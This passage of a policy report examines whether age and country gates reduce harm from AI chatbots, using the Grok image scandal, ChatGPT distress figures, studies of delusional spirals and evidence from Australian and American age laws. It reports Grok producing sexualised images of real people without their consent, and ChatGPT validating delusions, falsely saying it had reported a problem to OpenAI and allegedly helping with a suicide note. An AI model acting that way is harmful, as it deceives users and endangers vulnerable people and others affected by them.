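These omissions do not prove that xAI never tested the edit button. The UK regulator Ofcom set out to examine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Tests before release can miss rare behaviours, but this one was not rare, and a tester who submitted a photograph of a clothed woman and asked for a bikini would probably have found it at once.

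Few people may have been available to run such a test. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

Virginia offered another explanation in a lawsuit filed in November 2026, alleging that xAI deliberately left out standard safeguards and promoted a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. According to Scripps News, the lawsuit also quotes xAI's published instructions to Grok, in which the company told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. If Virginia is right, testing alone would have changed little, because xAI had already accepted much of what a test would have found.

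### How many images Grok made

The most detailed estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It covers the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, when Grok's image feature produced about 4.6 million images. The researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 and used an AI tool to pick out photorealistic, sexualised images of people. The tool found 12,995, or 65% of the sample. If the same share held for all the images, the total would be:

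12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

That is about 190 images a minute. To find images of children, the researchers used an AI-assisted search, then checked by eye that the person shown was clearly under 18. They found 101 such images, or 0.5% of the sample. Each image in the sample represents about 231 in the full set, which implies a total of about 23,000.

A different random sample would have given a somewhat different result. For a rare event, the usual variation in a count is roughly its square root, which is about 10 here. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 in total. The same calculation gives the 3 million figure a margin of only about 30,000 either way.

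Mistakes by the AI tool matter more for the larger figure. The tool had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that are truly sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. If it did equally well on this sample, the true total would be between about 2.7 million, if all its mistakes were wrong flags, and about 3.3 million, if they were all misses.

"Sexualised" was defined broadly to include anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an invented woman in a swimsuit would count. The researchers did not examine the original photographs or the users' prompts, so they could not tell whether the people shown had consented, whether a photograph was already sexualised before Grok edited it, or whether Grok had made the image from text alone. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of people undressed against their will.

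The same caution applies to the estimate for images of children. It does not support Vergnolle's claim of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, because it has a margin of error in both directions and a picture of a child in a swimsuit could meet the researchers' definition without being illegal.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated from its own count that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on January 5, analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

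| Source | What it counted | Share of images or posts | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | About 3 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of people who were likely children | 0.5% | About 23,000 |
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
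| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None |

The shares measure different things, which is why they look far apart. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost 2 million of the nonprofit's estimated 3 million images showed women, which is close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. In the AI Forensics sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal clothing, or roughly 43% of all images. The three counts are fairly consistent about women, but none shows whether the women consented.

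AI Forensics also found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the 0.5% in the other sample, but it includes 18-year-olds and images that were not necessarily sexualised. AI Forensics used one of Google's models to judge age, and software often gets teenagers' ages wrong.

### Payment, refusal and the geoblock

The January measures combined three controls. The first, the payment requirement, applied to users regardless of what they asked for. It could stop people who were unwilling to pay, and perhaps deter others who did not want their bank details linked to such a picture. But subscribers could make the same pictures as before, and everyone else could use the free web version instead. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the payment requirement "simply made that generation profitable".

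The second, behaviour-level control made Grok refuse to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It applied to all users, including subscribers, in every country. It could protect a woman in Brazil from a user in Canada without the company knowing where either of them was. However, it works only if the software recognises that the photograph shows a real person and that the edit would put them in revealing clothing, and only in the versions of Grok where the company has installed it.

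The third was a geoblock on generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, which applied only where such images were illegal. It covered requests that the editing rule might miss, such as one for a picture of a named singer made from text alone. The company had to decide what the law was in each country and infer where the user was. It could leave the feature on in a country where sharing such a picture is illegal but making it is not.

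Suppose a man asks Grok to edit a photo of a colleague in Leeds to show her in her underwear. Grok refuses if he is in the UK and the geoblock works, but if he is in a country where the picture is legal, he can make it and send it to her office. A refusal based on the request rather than the user's location would apply in both cases.

Press reports sometimes confused the last two controls, the geoblock and the worldwide limit on editing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) said X had promised to stop Grok from undressing real people only where this was illegal, which left out the worldwide limit. The difference matters when judging later tests, because the geoblock is designed to let Grok make an image where it is legal, but Grok should refuse to undress a real person in a photograph in any country.

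A geoblock lets a company comply with dozens of national laws without imposing the strictest one everywhere. It also leaves harmless edits of real people in swimwear available in some countries. A swimmer, for example, might want a better background for a photograph of herself at a competition. But a geoblock, like a worldwide block, would not check whether the person pictured had consented, so the swimmer could not make her edit in a restricted country, while a harasser elsewhere could still edit pictures of other people.

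### Tests after the restrictions

The restrictions did not reliably stop Grok from making sexualized images of real people. On January 22, more than a week after the new limits, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said the standalone app was reportedly still undressing real people. Ofcom later said xAI had also restricted the standalone service in January, so that people could not generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. Both accounts could be true if the restriction worked only in some places or failed with some requests.

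Reuters published its own tests of Grok in early February. Grok continued to generate sexualised images of people even when users explicitly warned that the subjects did not consent, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. A chatbot rarely gets clearer information about consent than such a warning, so the safeguards failed in an easy case. The tests do not show how often ordinary users got past the new limits. The company did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

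A later IBTimes UK report, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still hosted on Grok's platform in June. This is weaker evidence about the restrictions, because a site can keep hosting old images long after it stops generating new ones. A separate problem is that limits on generating images do not remove those already online. According to The Independent, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the nonprofit's sample were still on X on January 15.

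None of this measures how much the restrictions reduced the number of images. The large estimates for December and January end on January 8, the day before the first restriction. To separate the effects of the three controls, researchers would need counts from after January 14, broken down by the user's country and the version of Grok they used. They would also need to allow for the scandal, which may have discouraged some users and attracted others.

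The company made further changes after talks with Ofcom. By October 2026, people with UK network addresses could no longer view, make or share pornographic images with the standalone service's image generator, according to Ofcom. The company had also stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. These changes apply to adults as well as children, although Ofcom presented them as protection for children. The image geoblock is wider than the one X announced in January because it also covers viewing, so a picture made abroad should not open in the UK through the service.

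### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

Ofcom opened its investigation into X in January under the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on harmful online content. On January 15, Ofcom called X's newly announced limits a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. The UK's data-protection regulator opened a separate investigation.

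By October 14, Ofcom had gathered extensive evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law, but it had not issued a provisional decision. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its duties, it must let X respond before making a final decision. The inquiry covers images made with Grok on X but not those made in the standalone Grok service, because the Act has gaps in how it treats chatbots.

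The investigation also found that X's age gate was faulty and, in certain circumstances, let accounts not verified as belonging to adults open pornography that X had meant to restrict. X changed its service, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. The regulator secured this better age check before it had decided anything about the photographs edited to undress people.

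The European Commission's investigation was still open on December 3, when Vergnolle called it a critical test of the Digital Services Act. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the Act in a separate case, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Investigations under the Act are often slow, and the Commission defends its pace by saying that its decisions must hold up in court. It has reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies.

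California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation into Grok in January. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a September 30 press release about OpenAI, mentions the Grok investigation but gives no outcome.

On November 23, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over Grok's images, using their consumer protection laws. They accuse Grok's maker, SpaceX Super Intelligence, of misleading people about Grok's safety, and they want damages, penalties and court orders to stop the alleged violations. SpaceX bought the company in February and gave it that name in October. More than a dozen individuals have also sued, according to NDTV. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her. The company replies that obviously fictitious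 AI images cannot breach anyone's right to privacy.

The company blames users. It says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and it has sued at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material. Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* quotes a post in which X's safety team said that people who made explicit deepfakes had "deliberately" broken the terms of service. Users are responsible for what they ask for, and banning or prosecuting the worst of them could deter others. But courts can deal with only a tiny share of the people involved when a tool produces about 190 sexualised images a minute.

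Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned companies from selling, operating or using AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies only in the EU, so a company could respond with another geoblock. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from these tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban is the best answer while the Commission has yet to enforce the existing rules against X.

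## Which differences in risk do the gates miss?

Country and age gates check facts about a user that stay the same from one conversation to the next, so they admit the same person to harmless and dangerous conversations alike. The harm depends on what the system does, what condition the user is in, how long they have been talking to it, and who else is affected. All of these can change within a week.

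Suppose a 45-year-old man in Chicago asks a chatbot for a lentil soup recipe on Monday. By Thursday he has hardly slept for three nights, and he asks it to confirm that his neighbour is sending him messages through the street lights. On Saturday he uploads a photograph of her and asks for a picture of her in her underwear. The recipe is harmless, but agreeing about the street lights may make him more ill, and producing the picture would harm his neighbour, who may never have used a chatbot. As with Grok, a more accurate check of the user's age and location would not protect her, while Claude's age gate would turn away a 15-year-old who wanted only the recipe.

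### How much harm a gate can remove

A simple formula shows what limits the effect of a gate:

share of total harm removed = s × e × (1 − d)

The excluded group is everyone the gate is meant to keep out, such as people under 18. That group's share of all the harm is *s*, and the gate stops a fraction *e* of the group. A fraction *d* of the prevented harm then returns as people move to other services or routes.

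Take an age gate with s = 0.10, e = 0.88 and d = 0.20. The value of e matches the press report that OpenAI's age prediction missed about 12% of minors, and the other two values are assumptions. Without the gate, minors would suffer 10 out of every 100 units of harm. The gate stops 88% of them and so prevents 8.8 units, provided that the minors it misses are at no greater risk than those it catches. Displacement restores a fifth of this, or about 1.8 units, which leaves a reduction of 7%:

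0.10 × 0.88 × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.07

A more accurate age check would add little. A gate that stopped every minor would remove 8% of the harm, or 10% if there were also no displacement. The other 90% falls on adults, whom the gate admits on purpose. But if minors suffered 60% of the harm, a gate with the same errors and displacement as now would remove 42%.

A realistic value of s depends on how much riskier the system is for minors than for adults. The Wall Street Journal's figure of about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users under 18 and OpenAI's total of 900 million imply that roughly one user in nine is a minor. The table uses that proportion and leaves e and d unchanged.

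| Risk to each minor, compared with an adult | Minors' share of the harm (s) | Harm removed by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 11% | 8% |
| 2 times | 20% | 14% |
| 4 times | 33% | 23% |
| 12 times | 60% | 42% |

The first example therefore slightly understated how much the gate could help, because it implied that each minor is at a little less risk than an adult. The second overstated it, because each minor would have to be at 12 times an adult's risk. Even if each minor were at four times the risk, two-thirds of the harm would fall on adults.

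The value of s also differs between harms. Only children can suffer the harm of a chatbot having sexual conversations with a child, so s is 1 and the example gate would remove about 70% of that harm. Accurate age checks mattered much more for OpenAI's planned adult mode than they do for most uses of ChatGPT. For country gates, s varies in the same way. It is high for the unauthorised copying that worries Anthropic, because much of that copying comes from Chinese companies, although the number of exchanges those companies allegedly obtained suggests that e is not high. A company that turns away everyone in Ethiopia prevents only Ethiopia's share of the harm from a chatbot encouraging delusions.

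OpenAI moves suspected minors to a teen version instead of excluding them, so the result also depends on how well that version works. If it prevented half the harm to the teenagers placed in it, and none of them left, the first example would give 4.4% instead of 7%. If refused users move to a more dangerous service, d can exceed 1, in which case the gate increases harm.

### Distress among ChatGPT's users

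The rates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) cover everyone who uses the service in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied the first rate by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The table uses the same calculation for all three rates.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
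| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would not give an accurate total. False alarms are also a problem with conditions this rare, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

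The first two rows count people in distress, many of whom may have been ill or suicidal before they opened ChatGPT. The company published no breakdown by age, so the rates don't give a value for s. They show that the group for whom a bad answer could be most dangerous is very large, and that someone can enter or leave it within days while their age group stays the same.

News reports still apply these rates to ChatGPT's growing number of users. Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* cites a calculation by the American broadcaster NPR that 0.15% of 900 million users is 1.35 million people a week. The calculation assumes the rate has not changed, but OpenAI has since replaced its models.

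OpenAI claimed in 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had reduced ChatGPT's undesirable answers by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance. It judged the answers against its own guidelines, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. More recently, the company reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*).

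These are company tests, and a drop in bad answers may not reduce harm by the same amount. But an improvement to the model can reach users of every age. If harm fell by 65%, as bad answers did, the update would reduce harm more than the example gate does when minors suffer 60% of it.

### Topic, state of mind and length of use

Anthropic admits only adults to Claude, so conversations with it provide better evidence about people who have passed an age gate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions, which they call disempowerment potential. One of Anthropic's models rated the relevant conversations on a scale from none to severe. A conversation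 in which the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, for instance, would be rated severe.

About 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In about 1 in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. At these rates, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second.

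Most of these ratings concern what could happen to a user. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and some users had gone on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. The true rate is probably higher, because people who act on a false belief do not always tell the chatbot.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. An adult who asks Claude to fix a program and later to judge his marriage moves from one of the safest subjects in the study to the riskiest.

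Rates of disempowerment potential were also higher in conversations with users who were more vulnerable, more attached to Claude or more dependent on it. The distortion of beliefs usually grew during the conversation, as the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger claim on the answer. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average, so a company that relied on its users' approval could easily miss the problem.

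Sharma and colleagues did not compare age groups, and some people in the sample may have been minors who had lied about their age. The ratings of Anthropic's product came from Anthropic's own model, although more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's. But the differences between subjects are large, and an age gate does not adjust for them.

Very long conversations may carry a separate risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

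The researchers could not tell whether romantic messages prolonged the conversations or long conversations led to romance. They had also sought out people who had been harmed, so their percentages do not apply to ordinary users. Still, the finding gives companies a reason to monitor how long someone has been talking. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University says time spent with an AI companion is likely a key indicator of unhealthy use, and suggests stepping in when anyone exceeds a certain amount.

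OpenAI already does something similar, but its rule depends partly on age. ChatGPT for Teens suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). OpenAI introduced gentler reminders during long sessions in 2025 and has since said that teenagers receive them more often.

Teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% go beyond three hours in a row, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Two per cent of 100 million teenagers would still be 2 million people. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the reminders work, but some of those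 teenagers would have stopped anyway. An adult who has been talking for six hours may need a reminder more than a 16-year-old who has been revising for ten minutes.

### Adults who came to harm

Most of the people in one of the few collections of reported harm are adults. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through an online form. About half came from the affected people themselves and the rest from relatives, partners and others who knew them. The median age was 35, and 13 reports (7.0%) concerned someone under 18.

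If that 7% were the true value of s, the example gate would remove about 5% of the harm, but the 7% figure is unlikely to be that precise. The sample consists of people who found the group and chose to report, and children may be less likely to do either. The researchers could not verify the accounts or establish that a chatbot had caused the harm, and they warn against using the data to estimate how common such harm is.

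The reports are more useful as evidence of what can happen to people who pass an age gate. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Only about a third of all the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness. Some people may have left theirs out, but even a gate that asked about psychiatric history could miss many people at risk.

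Allan Brooks, who was 48, shared his full transcripts, so his case is unusually well documented. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, describes how ChatGPT encouraged him for nearly a month to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, it falsely claimed to be doing so. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, so they could detect a problem that a check of Brooks's age would have missed.

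Other accounts rest largely on lawsuits whose claims the courts have not yet tested. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, reports on Austin Gordon, who died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died after reducing her medication, allegedly on ChatGPT's guidance. Her parents are suing OpenAI. Click.ro's *ChatGPT, acuzat că a contribuit la moartea unei tinere cu epilepsie*, which relays a New York Times investigation, says she first used the chatbot for practical matters such as health insurance, but by 2025 was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week. When she worried about side effects, it initially advised her to talk to her doctor, but later allegedly told her she could change the dose herself without informing him.

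People who already use a chatbot for everything else can gradually start asking it for personal advice, which the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei calls "relational drift" in Mills Rodrigo (2026), *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*. Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT also began with everyday questions, according to Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. She later told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she largely hid from her therapist and family, and it helped edit her suicide note before she died in February 2025.

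The best-known case of a teenager shows the same drift. Adam Raine, 16, first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*. His parents blame OpenAI for his death. The company denies responsibility and says he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used its product. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, so even a perfect age check would have let him in. A teen version with working safeguards might have helped him, but OpenAI had not yet introduced one.

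Some lawsuits allege harm to people other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT had strengthened his suspicions of people close to him. In another lawsuit, James Gates claims that his wife used ChatGPT to explore how to poison him. Prosecutors charged her in 2025 but later dropped the case for lack of evidence. The ages of Adams and Gates could not have affected what ChatGPT told someone else.

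Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, counts at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. The count does not establish that ChatGPT caused any of them. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have died by suicide even if it had no effect on them.

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (August 2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors. It said minors may be more susceptible but described the scientific evidence about them as limited.

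### Harmless uses that a gate blocks

A gate that refuses a whole group also blocks what most of its members wanted to do. If their conversations carried the same risk as those in the Claude study, the gate would block about 1,300 conversations for each one with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. At ten times the risk, it would block about 130 for each one. Some of those conversations would carry other risks, but many would be about homework or code.

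The loss is easiest to see with country gates. A programmer in Ethiopia who cannot open Claude loses help with software, the largest category of use in the study and one of the safest. The rule may serve a legal or security purpose, but it excludes her regardless of what she wants to write.

Teenagers excluded by an age gate would most obviously lose help with schoolwork. OpenAI says that users with access to its teen version sent more education-related messages and used study tools, according to The Korea Times. OpenAI wants to keep those users, and its claim does not show that they learned more. Still, the claim suggests that excluding them would prevent a good deal of ordinary use as well as dangerous use.

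Mental health is harder to classify. ITIF, which opposes banning minors from chatbots, cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used them for mental-health advice, and points out that more than 122 million Americans live with a shortage of mental-health professionals. A frightened 15-year-old with no therapist nearby might get useful advice from a chatbot, or an answer that makes things worse. An age gate prevents both, and whether that leaves the teenager better off depends on how the model behaves and what other help the teenager can find.

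Whether a 7% reduction in harm justifies a gate therefore depends on what the people kept out lose. The gate is easier to defend if teenagers get a version that still helps with algebra than if they lose the service altogether. A larger reduction can justify a larger loss. If minors suffered 60% of the harm from some feature and gained little from it, excluding them would be reasonable even with a mediocre age check.

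### The case for treating minors differently

Supporters of age gates can accept all this and still defend them, because age predicts vulnerability, though imperfectly. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of 100 studies on young people and AI (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), treats everyone under 18 as an at-risk user. Children and teenagers are still changing rapidly, cognitively and emotionally, and they have little power over the companies and institutions whose systems they use. If a minor's risk is four times an adult's, a safeguard that is equally effective for both prevents four times as much harm for the minor.

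The formula also leaves out a moral difference between adults and children. Society generally lets adults take risks with their own wellbeing, but expects companies and parents to protect children from risks they may not understand. A small reduction in total harm may matter a good deal if it prevents serious harm to children.

Few supporters expect the gate to achieve this alone. OpenAI uses age to decide who gets its teen protections and parental controls. Some of these would be unacceptable for adults, such as letting parents set quiet hours or receive an alert about a possible crisis. A company needs to estimate users' ages before it can offer these measures to the right people.

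The gate's value then depends on whether those measures work, and there is little evidence that they do. Saha and colleagues found that researchers had proposed responses to most of the risks in their review but had built few of them and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. In one study they cite, the best moderation system missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and AI. In other studies they cite, companion chatbots responded badly to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises.

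Common Sense Media's October 2026 audit of ChatGPT for Teens found a similar weakness. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders from more than a dozen accounts, and no parent received a timely alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. If it is right, ChatGPT could identify a user as a teenager and still fail to respond in time to that user's state.

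An age gate at 18 also leaves out people just above the limit. Mills Rodrigo cites a survey in which 13.1% of people aged 13 to 21 had consulted generative AI for mental-health advice, rising to 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. The older group was more likely to have used generative AI for a purpose in which a bad answer can do serious damage, although that does not make an 18-year-old more vulnerable than a 15-year-old.

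Mahari worries that policymakers will rely too much on age gates and leave adults with few safeguards. The Virginia study recommends reducing extreme harms for all users and regulating features such as sycophancy rather than particular content. Saha and colleagues add that systems that protect the people least able to protect themselves tend to become safer for everyone.

These positions are compatible with an age gate as long as companies also give adults the protections that both groups need. The 45-year-old in Chicago could reasonably object if his chatbot shut down at ten every night. He would lose much less if it refused to confirm that his neighbour was signalling to him through the street lights.

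## Is there evidence that gating reduces harm?

Age gates have reduced the number of accounts that minors hold, and some have reduced use, but the main studies have not shown that fewer people are harmed. Ma and colleagues note that regulators require age checks on the assumption that accurately establishing a child's age will reduce the risks to children.

Accounts, use and harm can change separately. A 14-year-old who loses her TikTok account may watch just as many videos as a guest. She may also spend less time online but come to more harm if she moves to a worse service.

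There is little direct evidence on whether gating chatbots reduces harm. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors could have provided some, but the anecdotes and Reddit posts about it do not show how much minors' use fell or whether they were better off. The closest comparisons come from social media and pornography, where governments have imposed age limits on whole populations.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

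Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The law penalizes companies, by up to A$49.5 million, but not children or parents. It covers only accounts, so children can still watch whatever a platform shows without a login.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running the official evaluation of the law. The first results, in *Early days, early insights* (2026), compare answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and about three months after. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. About 13% of the children went from having an account to having none, but most of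 them (10% of all the children) kept using a platform without an account of their own.

Half of the children who still had an account said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% had passed an age check that got their age wrong.

The children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and wellbeing did not change. But so few of them left social media that the survey could have missed a benefit from leaving. If stopping improved a child's wellbeing by half a standard deviation, a substantial effect, and 4.4% of the children stopped, the group's average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. The smallest statistically significant changes in the survey were about four times that size. eSafety also had no comparison group of children not covered by the law, and it left most of its questions about online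 harm to a later survey.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared adolescents just below the age limit of 16 with those just above it. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. They recruited 436 adolescents, but only 87 were close enough to 16 for the main analysis of daily use. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The result is therefore compatible with a large effect or with none.

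The study's simpler comparison may show a small effect. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The groups were small, though, and their use might have diverged without the law. The study did not measure harm. Luke Wolfenden, one of the researchers, says in EducationHQ's *Australia’s social media age restrictions showing limited early impact* that it "focuses on access and use rather than broader outcomes".

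Any early effect may also fade. In surveys from March and April 2026, 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance fell to about 5% two months later. Max Planck Society's *Social media* gives 6% for the later survey, which covered 792 teenagers. Only 423 of them had also taken part in April, so the change in respondents may explain some of the fall.

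Peer pressure is one possible explanation. Teenagers said they would comply only once two-thirds of their peers had, and they saw those who complied as less popular. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a ban could also work through fear of punishment or difficulty of access. But Australian teenagers face no punishment, and many platforms had not asked their age.

### Age checks on pornography in Britain and the United States

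Britain has required pornographic websites to use strict age checks since July 2025. Barnes and colleagues cite figures from Ofcom and the BBC that access to these sites fell by 30% to 50%. They also cite an age-check company's claim that some VPN subscriptions rose by more than 1,000%, although that increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. Tech Policy Press reported that websites that ignored the rules gained many British visitors in the first month.

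Use may have fallen less than measured access. If the counts relied on network addresses, a man in Leeds using a Dutch VPN would have dropped out of the British total while still watching the same videos. The figures also do not separate minors from adults or measure harm.

Researchers have studied the American laws in more detail. Louisiana's took effect in January 2023, and 24 other states have since passed similar ones. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) uses Google search data from 18 states and compares each state with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar trend before the law.

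According to the libertarian magazine Reason, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* found that after three months, searches for the largest website that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest one that did not comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Another version of the paper puts the fall in searches for the complying website at 46.6%. These percentages cannot be added together, because each starts from a different number of searches. A search also does not show whether the person went on to visit the site, or how old they were.

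Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed actual browsing. Their data came from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose devices recorded the websites they visited between 2022 and 2024, even through a VPN. They compared states where Pornhub, the largest pornographic website, had blocked access with states where it had not, and tracked use for up to eight weeks after each block. For every 100 hours that people had previously spent on the 25 largest sites:

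- 50 hours had been on sites that ignored the law and stayed open
- 30 hours continued on sites that complied, probably through VPNs
- 10 hours moved from sites that complied to sites that did not
- 10 hours stopped

The harm-reduction formula gives the same result when applied to hours. Half of the hours were on sites that complied (*s* = 0.5). The restrictions stopped 40% of those hours (*e* = 0.4), but half of what they stopped moved elsewhere (*d* = 0.5), so total hours fell by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. Displacement was much higher than the 20% in the earlier example.

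The panel included only adults, and Pornhub blocked everyone in most of these states instead of checking their ages, so the study mostly measures how adults respond to a location-based gate. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about minors and found conflicting clues. People aged 18 to 24 cut their use less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also cut back less. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without them.

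The table shows which outcomes each source measured.

| Source | People studied | Accounts | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | Australians aged 10 to 15 | Down from 52.4% to 42.1% | Down from 85.9% to 81.5% | No change in wellbeing; most online harms left for later |
| Barnes and colleagues | Australians aged 12 to 16 | No before-and-after comparison | No clear effect | Not measured |
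| Bursztyn and colleagues | Australian teenagers | Not measured separately | Compliance fell to about 5% | Not measured |
| British figures cited by Barnes and colleagues | Visitors of all ages | Not measured | Access to pornographic sites down 30% to 50% | Not measured |
| Lang and colleagues | Google users of all ages in 18 US states | Not measured | Searches only | Not measured |
| Brown and colleagues | US adults | Not measured | Time on pornographic sites down about 10% | Not measured |

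### How far the results apply to chatbots

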